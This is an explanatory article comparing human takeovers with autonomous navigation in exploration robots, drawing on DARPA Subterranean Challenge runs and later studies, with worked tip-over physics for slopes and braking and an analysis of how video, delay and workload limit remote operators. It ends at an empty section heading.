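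The supervisor drove the robot through the fog, betting that a large unexplored area lay on the other side. The drive took ten minutes and earned one point, for a fire extinguisher that the supervisor saw on the video. The other five points came within seven minutes of the supervisor handing back control. The robot explored the tunnel beyond the fog by itself and reported four of those five objects without help. Most of the takeover's value therefore came after it ended, because the supervisor drove only the stretch that the robot couldn't manage and then let it carry on.

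The operator's attempt to get the robot down the stairs failed because the radio link kept cutting out. The robot couldn't have planned the descent by itself, because its lidar covered only 16.5 degrees above and below the horizontal and did not detect the steps from the top. A Spot can also walk down stairs safely only backwards, and the team's software had no routine for that. An operator might make up for a gap like this in the software, but only where the radio link works.

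Meanwhile, the second Spot was exploring the cave section autonomously. At 39:46, twenty-two seconds after the supervisor started on the stairs with the first Spot, the second slipped on a slick rock and fell. It had no routine for getting up and was out of action for the remaining 20 minutes. The fall also upset its position estimate, which added a long, winding, nonexistent corridor to the map. The robot had scored the last of the points beyond the fog a minute before it fell.

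It is unclear whether an attentive supervisor would have prevented the fall, since many people who walked the course afterwards also slipped. But nobody can drive one robot while watching another closely. The workload also caused the supervisor to miss three further objects during the hour, despite receiving information about them. Biggie and colleagues say the supervisor could step in for one robot only because the others were running without supervision.

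### The same course with and without an operator

There is no run without a supervisor to compare with MARBLE's hour in the final. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, later made that kind of comparison, having led a team that tied for the top score in the same final. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) covers 12 experimental missions and four earlier cave runs analysed afterwards. In the cave runs, the operators used direct control for less than nine minutes out of four hours, mostly to send robots to new areas, and this led to 2 of the 16 objects found.

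In the experiment, two expert operators each ran three pairs of half-hour missions at a test site in Brisbane. Each mission used three or four robots, a mix of tracked vehicles and Spots, to search for 16 objects. In the first mission of each pair, the operator could steer the robots, give them destinations or mark areas as priorities. In the second, on the same course, the robots explored on their own and the operator could only confirm the objects they reported. A safety observer with an emergency stop followed each robot in both missions.

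| Missions | Course | Objects found with an operator | Objects found autonomously |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 15 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | 16 | 13 |
| 5 and 6 | 2 | 14 | 7 |
| 7 and 8 | 2 | 14 | 14 |
| 9 and 10 | 3 | 15 | 14 |
| 11 and 12 | 3 | 16 | 16 |
| Total | | 90 | 79 |

Robinson and colleagues give the autonomous total as 81 out of 96, but the individual mission results add up to 79. The difference matches two objects in mission 8 that came in after time was up.

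Missions 5 and 6 account for 7 of the 11 objects separating the totals. An added obstacle had left a narrow passage on that course, and the autonomous robots failed to explore much of the area behind it. The operator thought that someone needed only to drive a robot past a chair and a little further for it to start generating exploration tasks again. That would have been the same kind of help as in MARBLE's fog. A takeover would probably have been very valuable in mission 6, but in mission 8, on the same course, the robots found 14 objects without any steering. In three of the six pairs, the operator made no difference to the score.

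The gap between the totals also reflects far more than manual override. Operators used direct control for only about two minutes per mission on average. For 70% of mission time, the robots navigated by themselves on tasks the operator had directed. The experiment shows the value of having an operator at all, and the operators mostly left the planner in charge.

Steering took time away from other work. When operators could intervene, they took an average of 1 minute 43 seconds to look at a newly detected object, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds when they could only watch. They then took another 1 minute 41 seconds to submit it for a point, compared with 31 seconds when only watching. However, the autonomous missions always came second, so the operators already knew the course and may have found it easier to recognise what the robots sent back.

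Robinson and colleagues counted five safety events. Three happened in autonomous missions: one robot caught on equipment, one fell, and one pulled on temporary fencing. The other two happened in missions with an operator: an observer stopped a robot on a steep ramp before it could fall, and a robot fell into a ditch. They treat the lower count as an advantage of human involvement, but a difference of one event in twelve missions is too small to show that. The observers may also have affected how the operators behaved. One operator admitted not concentrating much on safety because people were watching the robots.

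In interviews, the operators gave examples for and against taking over. After mission 2, an operator said that a person would have steered the Spot away from the grass where it fell, but wasn't sure this would have helped. After mission 8, the other operator described a tight doorway where the robot's door controller had worked: "I probably would have done more damage had I tried to take over". In the matching mission, the same operator had taken over from the door controller because it was wasting time. The operators also recalled an earlier cave run in which they took over because they didn't trust the autonomy, and rolled robots over.

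Impatience was a common reason for taking over. One operator said that the software needs time to plan and slows down when the robot is off its path, and that a person can avoid both delays. Watching the autonomous missions made the operators less inclined to step in. Several times they said that a robot had done something they would have corrected but still covered the area.

### How often people take over

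Miller and colleagues tested SPOMP on active roads and car parks, where three wheeled robots had to visit clusters of parked cars. The robots covered 17.8 kilometres autonomously over four experiments of about half an hour each. A safety driver followed each robot and could take over at any time. The researchers report that robots mostly spent 1–3% of the time under manual control, with around five takeovers per robot in each experiment. That figure excludes speed bumps, which the drivers handled to spare the robots wear, and moving obstacles such as cars, which the planner was not designed to avoid.

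| Experiment | All manual driving | Without moving obstacles and speed bumps |
|---|---|---|
| First urban run | 17.9% | 11.9% |
| Second urban run | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| Third urban run | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Rural run | 3.7% | 1.8% |

The lower figures are a fairer test of what the planner was built to do, but anyone deciding how many operators to employ needs the higher ones, because real roads have traffic. In the third urban run, which lasted 28 minutes, 12% amounts to about ten minutes of manual driving across the three robots. One remote operator might have managed that if the takeovers had come one at a time, but the experiment had a driver beside every robot.

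In most of these takeovers, the software had treated ground as safe when the driver thought it wasn't, the opposite of the mistake in MARBLE's cave. Kerbs were the most common cause, especially from above, where a drop looks much like a gentle slope. The robots also drove at poles and chairs very close to them, and sometimes tried to go underneath large trucks. Miller and colleagues say that some of the robots might have fitted underneath and that the driver intervened out of caution. Some of the manual time therefore reflects how careful the drivers were.

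More recent runs, on an easier kind of task, needed less help. Matsuzawa, Irie and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W*, sent a four-legged robot with wheels for feet around a 2.8-kilometre route in the Japanese city of Tsukuba. The route, shared with pedestrians, included pavements, a park and three sets of stairs. The robot finished all six of its autonomous runs in December 2025, each lasting over an hour, and completed four of them without intervention.

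In one of the other two cases, a traffic cone blocked the way in a zone where the team had turned off obstacle avoidance to keep the robot from swerving onto the road. The person walking with the robot moved the cone. In the other, the robot was going around a parked truck when an oncoming vehicle appeared from a blind spot, and the person pressed the emergency stop until the vehicle had passed. Nobody steered the robot in either case. Using a joystick to avoid the vehicle would have been slower than pressing the emergency stop, and the cone could simply be moved by hand.

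Unlike the robots in the underground challenge, this robot had a detailed map made in advance and a fixed route. A person also had to confirm at crossings that it was safe to go on, which the team did not count as an intervention. Matsuzawa and colleagues mention earlier tests of a similar robot by another group, in which people stepped in as a precaution, because path planning had failed after the surroundings changed, or because the robot had lost its position. A better planner can reduce the last two kinds of takeover, but precautionary takeovers depend on how far the person trusts the robot.

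### What would have happened otherwise

By MARBLE's own count, four of its five takeovers succeeded. The supervisor chose when to take over, so this doesn't show that taking over works 80% of the time in general. The value of taking over at a given moment in a mission is A − B, where A is the team's final score if the person takes over and B is its final score if the robot carries on alone. The record of a mission gives A for the moments when someone took over and B for all the others, but never both for the same moment.

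Operators try to take over when B looks low, usually because the robot appears stuck. If they judge this well, their takeovers will help more than takeovers at random moments, so a good record doesn't justify taking over more often. Operators who misjudge it get credit for rescues the robot didn't need. The choice can depend as much on the operator as on the robot. One of the two CSIRO operators reported wanting to intervene more on a day when they were in a bad mood, and the other named "panic" as a trigger for taking the controls.

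The two takeovers that kept the Huskies from leaving the course succeeded, but they may not have been needed. The planner already treated the area outside the entrance as explored, so the robots should not have gone there even without intervention. Biggie and colleagues attribute both takeovers to an abundance of caution.

The cave takeover is a stronger example of a rescue, because the planner's size limits had ruled out the corridor leading to the cavern. But when the Spot later left the cavern, it walked back through the same corridor autonomously. The map may have been more complete after the first pass, or the corridor may have been easier from the other side. The robot might also have eventually found its own way in.

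There is some direct evidence about B in the fog case. A snapshot of the planner from what appears to be the start of this takeover shows a path to part of the urban section that no robot had yet seen, so the robot had somewhere else to go and might have scored there. The fire extinguisher that the supervisor spotted during the drive also appeared in the other Spot's saved images, which the supervisor checked near the end of the hour, so at least one of the six points was probably available without the takeover.

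If the robots would otherwise have found nothing in those 14 minutes, the two takeovers were worth eight points, and without them MARBLE would have finished fifth instead of third. Eight is closer to an upper limit than to a fair estimate, because the robots might have found some objects anyway. The takeovers were probably still worth several points, since a robot found five of the six objects from the fog takeover while exploring the tunnel beyond the fog.

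Robots also get out of trouble without help. On the last Tsukuba run, the Go2-W collided with another team's robot and their wheels tangled. The Go2-W's motors heated up sharply as they strained, then the robots came apart and both drove on. If someone had taken over a few seconds before they separated, the log would have shown a successful rescue, even though the robot didn't need one.

Pairing whole missions, as CSIRO did, gives an estimate of both A and B, but only for an operator's work as a whole, and luck heavily affects each pair. A simulator can estimate both for a single moment. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) showed 27 people the same four recordings of a simulated robot exploring tunnels. Each person could intervene once per recording by placing waypoints. The researchers then ran the simulation forward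 from that point and compared the area the robot covered with the area it covered when left alone.

The robot covered more ground after interventions by expert and intermediate users than it did alone. For novices, the difference was not statistically significant, and some of their interventions made things worse. Novices stepped in earlier, at the first sign of a stall, while the others gave the robot more time to recover. Among the people who rated their confidence, novices averaged 7.0 out of 10, about the same as the experts' 6.8.

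In one of the four tunnels, the robot did better alone than with human help. It made steady progress until late in the run, when it chose to go back down a long tunnel it had already explored instead of entering a short new one. Only a few people noticed that mistake and corrected it.

The study is a limited guide to manual override. Only five of the participants were experts, and the statistical tests appear to treat each person's four interventions as coming from different people, which would make the results look more certain than they are. The researchers also built failures into all four scenarios, so the robot needed help more often than it might in ordinary use. Participants intervened by setting waypoints, which left the planner in charge of reaching them. With velocity commands, they could have forced the robot through a gap that the planner rejected, but could also have driven it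 into the wall.

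## What the planner was checking, and why a robot tips over without it

On rough ground, a planner avoids holes, steep slopes and high steps as well as walls, which are usually the easiest hazard for a driver to see. It also slows the robot where a turn or a hard stop could tip it over. Someone who takes over with direct velocity commands has to make all these judgements alone, often without knowing what the planner had calculated about the ground ahead.

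### Placing a model robot on the map

To judge ground that the robot hasn't reached yet, a planner has to predict how the robot would sit on it. *Autonomous Off-road Navigation over Extreme Terrains with Perceptually-challenging Conditions* (Thakker, Alatur and colleagues, 2020) describes how Team CoSTAR, another entrant in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, did this. The software sorts laser measurements into ground and obstacles, then places a virtual model of the robot on the ground. It fits a plane to the points under the model to estimate the robot's tilt. It rules out the position if the tilt is too steep or if too many obstacle points fall inside the robot's body, as can happen with a rock under its belly or an overhang above it.

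Drop-offs are harder to detect because a laser scanner often can't measure the inside of a hole. Where the software finds too few ground points around a gap, it treats the gap as a drop-off and rules the area out.

Biggie and colleagues used a similar method for MARBLE's robots, on a map made of cubes 15 centimetres across. The check on each possible position has these steps:

1. Draw a rectangle at that position with the robot's length and width.
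2. Project the rectangle straight down onto the mapped ground.
3. Check that enough of it has ground underneath.
4. Measure how much the height changes across it.
5. For a wheeled robot, average the roughness of the cubes below it.

The planner repeats this at a series of positions along each stretch of a path. For the four-legged Spots, it skips the roughness step and accepts a position despite the height change if enough of the cubes are labeled "stairs".

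The roughness score comes from the raw laser points, which show finer detail than the cubes. It runs from 0 to 1 and equals 40(1 − cos s)³ + 4K, where s is the angle of the surface and K its curvature. A smooth slope scores 1 at 45 degrees but only about 0.03 at 25 degrees. The score is therefore high for walls and railway tracks but close to zero for moderate slopes, which only the height check can catch. On a 25-degree side slope, the left and right wheels of a robot 0.55 metres wide differ in height by about 23 centimetres, or one and a half cubes.

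CoSTAR's later system covers a longer list of hazards. Dixit, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *STEP*, combine these checks into one risk value for each cell of the map:

| Hazard | What the software looks at |
|---|---|
| Collision | Distance to the nearest obstacle |
| Steps | Height difference between neighbouring cells |
| Tip-over | Slope and the robot's heading on it |
| Drop-offs | Gaps in the laser data where there should be ground |
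| Slipping | Shape and surface material of the ground |
| Bad data | Uncertainty in the sensors and position estimate |

The slipping check uses the strength of the laser reflections, because mud and water reflect the laser weakly. Thakker and colleagues had found that mud and water stopped some of their robots even where the shape of the ground looked safe.

### Choosing a speed for the slope

Whether a slope is safe also depends on the robot's speed and direction. The planner in *Terrain-Aware Kinodynamic Planning with Efficiently Adaptive State Lattices for Mobile Robot Navigation* (Damm, Gregory and colleagues, 2023) predicts a four-wheeled robot's roll (sideways tilt) and pitch (forward or backward tilt) at each point of a path, and uses them to set a speed limit. An ordinary map with one score per cell can't do this, because the robot tilts differently on the same cell depending on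 which way it is facing.

The speed limits are strictest where the roll is close to the robot's tipping point. They also drop sharply on even gentle downhill slopes, because turning away from the downhill direction at speed can make the robot skid or tip. The planner slows the robot on uphill slopes only when they are extreme. A robot that loses momentum partway up may slip or tip, and if the slope is too steep, it may be unable to turn around safely.

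The planner then works out a speed for every point in two passes. The forward pass increases the speed as quickly as the robot's acceleration limit allows, capping it wherever a terrain limit applies. The backward pass starts at the end of the path and makes sure the robot can brake in time for each limit. For example, a robot that is travelling at 2 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s² has to start slowing about 0.94 metres before a stretch with a limit of 0.5 m/s.

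Damm and colleagues compared this planner with an older one that ignored roll and pitch, on 2,093 planning problems from three outdoor sites. All of the older planner's paths broke the speed limits, and 376 (18%) broke the roll limits. The researchers chose those limits themselves and did not drive the paths, so a robot would not necessarily have rolled over on those 376.

The limits slow the robot considerably. The older planner's paths averaged 14 seconds as planned, but 34 seconds when slowed to obey the limits. The new planner found better routes, which took 28 seconds. An operator who takes over because the robot seems slow may therefore be removing a speed limit meant to keep it upright.

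Other planners use simpler rules. MARBLE's path-following software slowed the robot near obstacles and when the robot was pointing well away from its path, so the robot tended to take sharp turns slowly. STEP limits acceleration, lowers the maximum speed in riskier areas, and prepares an emergency stop in case every available path leads to a collision.

### What a joystick command skips

With a direct velocity command, nothing compares the robot's footprint with the ground, looks for a drop or predicts the robot's roll angle after the next half metre. Any limits in the wheel component still apply, but they are the same on a level floor as on a steep bank. If they are low enough to be safe on the bank, the robot will be slow everywhere else.

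An operator can replace some of these checks by looking at the camera images. Obstacles are the easiest to check for, at least in good light. The risk of tipping is much harder to judge, because it depends on forces that nobody outside the vehicle can feel.

### When the wheels lift

*Demonstrating HOUND* (Talia, Schmittle et al., 2023) derives the tip-over limit for a small off-road car, and the same derivation works for most wheeled robots. A robot moving at speed v and turning at rate ω accelerates towards the inside of the turn at v times ω. To someone riding on the robot, a force would seem to push its centre of mass towards the outside.

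If the robot tips, it pivots on the line where its outer wheels touch the ground. Two effects compete around that line. The outward push acts at the height of the centre of mass, h, and tries to tip the robot over. Its weight acts halfway between the wheels and holds the robot down. With m for the robot's mass, T for the track width (the distance between the left and right wheels), A_y for the sideways acceleration and A_z for the vertical one, the turning effects are:

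tipping: m · |A_y| · h

holding down: m · A_z · T/2

The inner wheels start to lift when the tipping effect equals the other. The mass cancels out, leaving the tip-over limit:

|A_y| / A_z ≥ T/(2h)

A heavier robot is therefore no more stable than a lighter one of the same shape. Stability depends on how wide the robot is and how high its mass sits.

A robot with a track width of 0.55 metres and its centre of mass 0.45 metres above the ground has a limit of 0.55/0.9, or about 0.61. On level ground A_z is just gravity, 9.81 m/s², so the wheels lift at a sideways acceleration of about 6.0 m/s². At 1 m/s, the robot would have to turn at 6 rad/s, almost a full revolution every second, to reach that acceleration. Few operators would do that by accident, which may be why driving on a flat floor gives people little sense of the danger.

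### The same turn on a side slope

On a side slope of angle φ, part of gravity pulls the robot sideways, downhill, and the part that presses it onto the ground is weaker than on level ground. If the outside of the turn is on the downhill side, gravity and the turn push the same way. The sideways acceleration is then vω + g sin φ, the vertical one is g cos φ, and the wheels start to lift at

vω = g cos φ · T/(2h) − g sin φ

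For the example robot on a 25-degree slope, this gives a limit of 5.43 − 4.15, or about 1.3 m/s². The same velocity command, a turn of 1.3 rad/s at 1 m/s, uses less than a quarter of the limit on flat ground but lifts the wheels on the slope.

| Side slope | Limit on vω | Turn radius at which wheels lift, at 1 m/s | At 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 6.0 m/s² | 0.17 m | 0.67 m |
| 10° | 4.2 m/s² | 0.24 m | 0.95 m |
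| 20° | 2.3 m/s² | 0.44 m | 1.8 m |
| 25° | 1.3 m/s² | 0.78 m | 3.1 m |
| 30° | 0.3 m/s² | 3.5 m | 14 m |

On a side slope of about 31 degrees, the limit reaches zero and the robot's wheels lift even if it is standing still. The gentle storeroom command (1.0 m/s and 0.8 rad/s) would lift them at between 27 and 28 degrees.

The height of the load matters just as much. If equipment stacked on the robot raises its centre of mass by 10 centimetres, the limit on the 25-degree slope drops from 1.3 to 0.3 m/s². A driver who learned to handle the empty robot could then tip it with a turn that was safe without the load.

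The direction of the turn also matters. When the robot is driving across the slope, steering uphill is more dangerous because it puts the outside of the turn on the downhill side. Steering downhill makes the two effects oppose each other, which raises the limit on the 25-degree slope to about 9.6 m/s². An operator whose robot is leaning badly may instinctively steer it back up the bank, which is more likely to tip it over than steering downhill. But if the operator steers downhill and keeps turning past straight down, the robot is again turning uphill.

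*Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) applies a similar limit to the speed and turning rate of a robot that steers by driving its left and right wheels at different speeds. In a simulation on undulating ground, ordinary path-following commands made the robot roll over on the chosen route. Like the derivation above, the paper assumes the wheels grip and stay on the ground.

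### Letting go on the way down

Braking can tip a robot forwards in the same way. It pivots on its front wheels, so half the track width gives way to the distance from the centre of mass to the front axle, b. On a downhill slope of angle θ, the rear wheels start to lift at a braking deceleration of

a = g cos θ · b/h − g sin θ

If the front axle of the example robot is 0.25 metres ahead of its centre of mass, the limit is about 5.5 m/s² on level ground and about 1.8 m/s² on a 20-degree slope.

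Suppose the operator is driving down that slope at 1 m/s and releases the dead-man control. The commanded speed drops to zero, and the wheel component stops the robot as quickly as its settings and motors allow. If this takes half a second, the deceleration averages 2 m/s², which is over the limit, and the rear wheels begin to lift. The robot starts to tip even though the operator used the dead-man control as intended. A lost radio link can have the same effect when the watchdog timeout runs out.

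Braking more gently adds little stopping distance at this speed. Braking at 1.5 m/s² takes 0.33 metres instead of 0.25, and stays under the limit. But the right setting depends on the slope. Even braking at 1 m/s², the figure used earlier for stopping distances, would lift the rear wheels on a slope of about 24 degrees.

Turning on the spot can also be risky, although v is zero and the turn adds almost no sideways acceleration. The example robot can stand across a slope of up to about 31 degrees, but facing downhill it starts to tip at about 29. If it is standing across a 30-degree slope and the operator turns it to face straight down, its rear wheels will lift.

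### Where the simple limit is wrong

The formula assumes that the tyres grip. On smooth ground, the robot slides before it reaches the tip-over limit if the coefficient of friction (the ratio of the greatest sideways grip to the force pressing the tyre down) is below T/(2h). Talia and colleagues estimated a coefficient of about 0.65, give or take 0.1, on outdoor tiles. The example robot's limit of 0.61 is within that range, so it might either slide or tip on those tiles. A robot that slides sideways can still tip if its wheels catch on a rock or kerb.

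A robot's wheels can also lift without the robot rolling over. *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* (Baxter, Epureanu and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure based on how far the centre of mass would have to rise before the vehicle balanced on the wheels of one side. On level ground, the example robot's centre of mass would have to rise 7.7 centimetres, so wheels that lift briefly will usually drop back. On the 25-degree side slope, it would have to rise only about 3 millimetres, which a small bump could cause. Treating wheel lift as the limit is therefore cautious on level ground but leaves very little margin on a steep slope.

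A limit calculated from the dimensions alone can be too high. Baxter and colleagues tested a full-size off-road vehicle, a Polaris MRZR, whose track width and centre-of-mass height give a T/(2h) of about 0.95, but the limit they found in practice was 0.51. Suspension may explain part of the gap, since a body that leans outwards moves its centre of mass towards the outer wheels. A builder can measure a stationary robot's limit by tilting it sideways until its wheels lift and taking the tangent of that angle, although this doesn't include the effects of bumps or of swaying in a turn.

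Bumps are the most serious omission. At the test site, the coefficient of friction was about 0.4, below the vehicle's rollover limit of 0.51. On smooth ground there, the tyres would always slide before a turn could tip the vehicle, so a planner that checks only sideways acceleration would never reject a turn as too dangerous. The vehicle could still roll over if a wheel hit a bank of earth at speed, or if it crossed quickly between slopes that lean in opposite directions. A calculation based only on v, ω and the average slope misses both cases.

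### A fixed angle, a formula and an expert driver

Many planners for slow robots only limit the roll angle. *Model Predictive Control for Aggressive Driving Over Uneven Terrain* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared that approach with a limit based on the physics above and with an expert human driver. The vehicle, a full-size Polaris RZR whose dimensions give a wheel-lift limit of about 0.69, drove in 15-metre-radius circles on a 10-degree hill.

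| Control | Highest ratio of sideways to vertical acceleration | How tested |
|---|---|---|
| Roll angle limited to 20° | Well above 0.61 | Simulation only |
| Physics-based limit | Set to 0.35 | Real vehicle |
| Expert driver | About 0.61 | Real vehicle |

The fixed 20-degree threshold failed because the hill never tilted the vehicle that far, so the rule didn't limit its speed, however tight the turn. Han and colleagues considered the rule too dangerous to test on the real vehicle, so the rollover they expected is a prediction.

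The physics-based planner slowed down in the right places. With a limit of 0.35, the formula allows about 8.7 m/s at the top of the circle, where the hill leans into the turn, but only 5.0 m/s at the bottom, where it leans away. The expert slowed in the same places but drove faster, and the vehicle was already slipping and tilting when the ratio reached about 0.61. Han and colleagues had raised the planner's limit in steps until the safety driver considered it too risky, which happened at only about half the calculated wheel-lift limit. That is a reason not to set a robot's limit at the theoretical maximum.

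A skilled driver can evidently get better performance from a vehicle than this planner did. But the expert was sitting in the vehicle and knew the terrain, so the result is weak evidence of how well someone could steer a robot through a camera.

The researchers also timed the two planners on longer courses with hills, ditches and vegetation:

| Course | Fixed-angle planner | Physics-based planner |
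|---|---|---|
| Tour, 2 km | 6 min 1 s | 5 min 28 s |
| Tour in reverse | 5 min 35 s | 5 min 48 s |
| Baja, 3 km | 11 min 22 s | 8 min 54 s |

The physics-based planner was 22% faster on the Baja course, but mainly because it slowed less for ditches, so the result doesn't show how well it prevents rollovers. On the reversed Tour it was slower. It wrongly predicted that the vehicle would leave the ground at the top of a steep hill. The vehicle instead had too little momentum and grip and began to stall, so the safety driver took over to protect the transmission belt.

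A robot can roll over even at low speed. In *Learning to Model and Plan for Wheeled Mobility on Vertically Challenging Terrain* (2023), small wheeled robots crossed piles of rocks that the researchers rearranged three times. Two simple controllers, one following fixed commands and the other a set of rules, finished no trials because the robots got stuck or rolled over. A planner that predicted the robot's motion over the rocks finished more trials than any other method, and drove more slowly. None of the controllers was a person reacting to what the robot did, so the comparison shows the value of looking ahead more than the danger of manual driving.

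Baxter and colleagues tested whether a planner could also handle bumps. Their planner models the suspension and each wheel separately, and lets wheels leave the ground as long as the vehicle isn't about to roll over. They compared it with a planner that limits only sideways acceleration, in 9,900 simulated trials at 5 to 10 m/s. Wherever the rollover rates clearly differed, the new planner's was lower. It also completed the route more often in 52% of the combinations of course, speed and terrain detail, and less often in 8%. Speed was fixed in each trial, so both planners could only steer and couldn't first slow down, as a cautious driver would.

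The trials on the real vehicle were slower, at 4 to 5.5 m/s, and much less conclusive. The new planner completed all 24 of its runs and the other planner 23 of 24. In the failed run, the vehicle bounced over a ridge with a wheel off the ground, slid left and headed for some trees. The safety driver took over and braked before it hit them.

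## What a remote operator cannot see or feel

The safety driver who braked before the trees was sitting in the vehicle, and so could feel a wheel leave the ground or a slide begin, and could look out in any direction. A remote operator knows only what the robot's sensors pick up, the radio link carries and the screen displays. *Experiences in teleoperation of land vehicles*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories in the US, reports that driving by video "places severe demands on the operator" because video carries less information than direct sight.

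### The floor in front of the wheels

Suppose the storeroom robot's camera is half a metre above the floor, and the bottom edge of its view is 20 degrees below the horizontal. The nearest floor the operator can see is then about 1.4 metres ahead. The operator cannot see a plank closer than that, and has to remember it until the wheels have passed. This blind strip matters because people following a path steer by the nearest part of it they can see, as Swanson (2013) found in simulations and physical tests.

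A forward camera also misses the sides. When a robot turns on the spot, its rear corners swing through space that the operator can't see. A low frame rate makes both problems worse. MARBLE's supervisor received roughly one image a second from the Spots, and at one image a second a robot driving at 1 m/s moves a metre between images.

More cameras help the operator. *NimbRo Rescue* (Schwarz, Rodehutskors and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot with seven, including one in each hand and one under the body that shows the wheels. The NimbRo team built it for the DARPA Robotics Challenge, which came before the underground contest and had robots drive a car, open a door and cross debris at a mock disaster site. The usefulness of ordinary colour images surprised the team, which works mainly on autonomy, where 3D laser maps get most of the attention. People interpret colour images easily, and the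 cameras are cheap and work in harsh light.

### Why a steep slope can look level

A camera fixed to a robot tilts with it, so on an even side slope the ground still runs straight across the picture, and only upright things such as walls and trees appear to lean. A cave or a bare bank may have nothing upright in view, and a 25-degree slope can then look like a level floor. On that slope, the example robot has less than a quarter of the margin it has on level ground for turning before the wheels lift.

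Depth is hard to judge too. *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework* (Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues, 2016) lists poor depth perception and restricted views among the reasons precise driving near objects is difficult for a remote operator. With a single camera, the operator has to infer distance from size, shading and movement, and a flight of stairs going down may show up only as a line across the floor.

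A tilt reading on the screen can make up for the missing horizon, but it shows only the robot's current tilt. Before the override, the planner was calculating the tilt a few metres ahead.

### Forces the operator can't feel

Talia and colleagues gave their car automatic rollover protection because an operator outside the vehicle can't feel a rollover coming. A driver in the seat feels the sideways push build up and can ease off, but an ordinary joystick feels the same in a gentle turn as in one that is about to lift the wheels. They left collisions to the operator, reasoning that a person watching the car can always prevent them. Their reasoning assumes that the operator can see the car directly. Someone relying on its camera can't count on preventing every collision.

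Speed can also be hard to control remotely. A joint team from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon University (WPI-CMU) entered a humanoid robot in the Robotics Challenge. *No Falls, No Resets*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, reports that the team's remote operators could easily steer the car the robot was driving, even with considerable delay, but struggled to control the car's speed by telling the robot how to press the accelerator. The team therefore had the software estimate the car's speed from stereo cameras and hold the speed the operator chose.

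Some dangers don't appear on the operator's screen because no sensor measures them. NimbRo's robot had springy legs, and in one run a leg bent so far under the body that the crew at the course feared a fall. The joint sensors couldn't detect this because all of the movement came from the springs. A model of the robot drawn from its joint angles would have shown the operator a normal stance.

### What delay does to stopping

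An operator reacts to an old picture, and the robot receives the reaction late. If the video takes τ_v seconds to arrive, the command takes τ_c to return, and the operator needs t to react, the robot's stopping distance is

d = v(τ_v + t + τ_c) + v²/(2a)

A robot moving at 1.5 m/s travels 2.1 metres before it starts to brake if the total delay is 0.4 s and the operator takes 1 s to react. Braking at 1 m/s² takes another 1.1 metres, so the robot stops after about 3.2 metres.

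| Speed | Before braking | Braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.7 m | 0.13 m | 0.83 m |
| 1 m/s | 1.4 m | 0.5 m | 1.9 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 2.1 m | 1.13 m | 3.2 m |
| 2 m/s | 2.8 m | 2 m | 4.8 m |

With 2 metres of clear floor, a robot can safely travel at only about 1.04 m/s if the operator has to notice the hazard and respond, compared with about 1.56 m/s if a half-second timeout stops it after a lost link.

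Reaction time accounts for more of the 3.2 metres than delay does, and a link with no delay would shorten the distance only to 2.6 metres. Slow video can add more distance than the delay. At one image a second, a hazard that appears just after one image stays invisible until the next, and a robot moving at 1.5 m/s can travel up to another 1.5 metres in that time.

### What delay does to steering

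When the link is delayed, an operator who corrects a drift to the left doesn't see the result at once and tends to correct further, so the robot swings too far to the right. The next correction also comes too late. Driving more slowly helps because the robot drifts less before the operator sees the effect of each correction.

In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), Chen, Wang and colleagues had 10 people drive a simulated robot along a route with a joystick, and delayed the commands by 0 to 500 milliseconds in steps of 100. The drivers slowed down and strayed further from the path as the delay grew, and both effects first became statistically significant between 200 and 300 milliseconds. Recordings of brain activity showed signs of a higher workload at shorter delays, between 100 and 200 milliseconds.

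Those signs levelled off at about 400 milliseconds, which Chen and colleagues suggest as the maximum allowable delay. That limit seems too high, since driving had already worsened well before then. The signs may have levelled off only because the drivers were already trying as hard as they could.

For a car, the limit may be lower. Khalil and Kwon (2026), in *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency*, ran 180 simulated drives in which a program replaced the remote driver, steering by the delayed camera images and aiming for a constant 30 km/h. The program completed every route with 150 milliseconds of video delay, but fewer than half with 225 milliseconds, in which the car covers about 1.9 metres. Delaying its commands as well made it perform worse.

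Unlike people, the program couldn't anticipate the delay or slow down for it, so its limit doesn't apply directly to human drivers. Swanson's drivers coped with delays of up to about 0.35 seconds. There is probably no single safe limit, because the effect of a delay depends on speed and on how sharply the route bends. Chen and colleagues and Khalil and Kwon added constant delays, but delays on a real network vary, which makes it harder for an operator to learn how far ahead to steer.

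### Driving while doing something else

Chiou and colleagues, at the University of Birmingham, tested what happens when a remote driver has a second task. Twenty-four people, 23 of whom produced usable data, took a simulated wheeled robot through a maze and back. In one part of the maze, the researchers added noise to the robot's laser readings, which made its autonomous navigation worse. In another, the driver had to say whether each of ten pairs of 3D shapes matched. The researchers told drivers to put the shapes ahead of driving.

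Each person drove once with the joystick only, once by clicking on destinations for the robot to reach by itself, and once with a button to switch freely between the two.

| Control | Average time | Average collisions | Workload rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joystick only | 429.6 s | 2.43 | 47.8 |
| Autonomy | 483.9 s | 0.61 | 35.2 |
| Operator's choice | 413.6 s | 0.57 | 41.4 |

Most of the joystick collisions happened when people tried to drive while doing the shape task. Drivers who were able to switch control could let the software drive while they looked at the shapes, and take over when noise disrupted it.

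Chiou and colleagues also calculated an overall score by adding 10 seconds for each collision, which put the joystick ahead of autonomy. With a penalty of more than about 30 seconds, autonomy comes out ahead, and a collision on a real mission could easily mean losing the robot.

The result for switching is encouraging, but the participants had trained with both the shapes and the noise. In the field, a distraction may come without warning, and Chiou and colleagues accept that an operator may be too preoccupied to hand over control. Letting the robot drive also didn't free people's attention completely. Participants took 33 seconds to complete a set of shapes with no robot to look after and 39 to 42 seconds with one, and the times did not differ significantly between the three kinds of control.

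### Arriving in the middle of a problem

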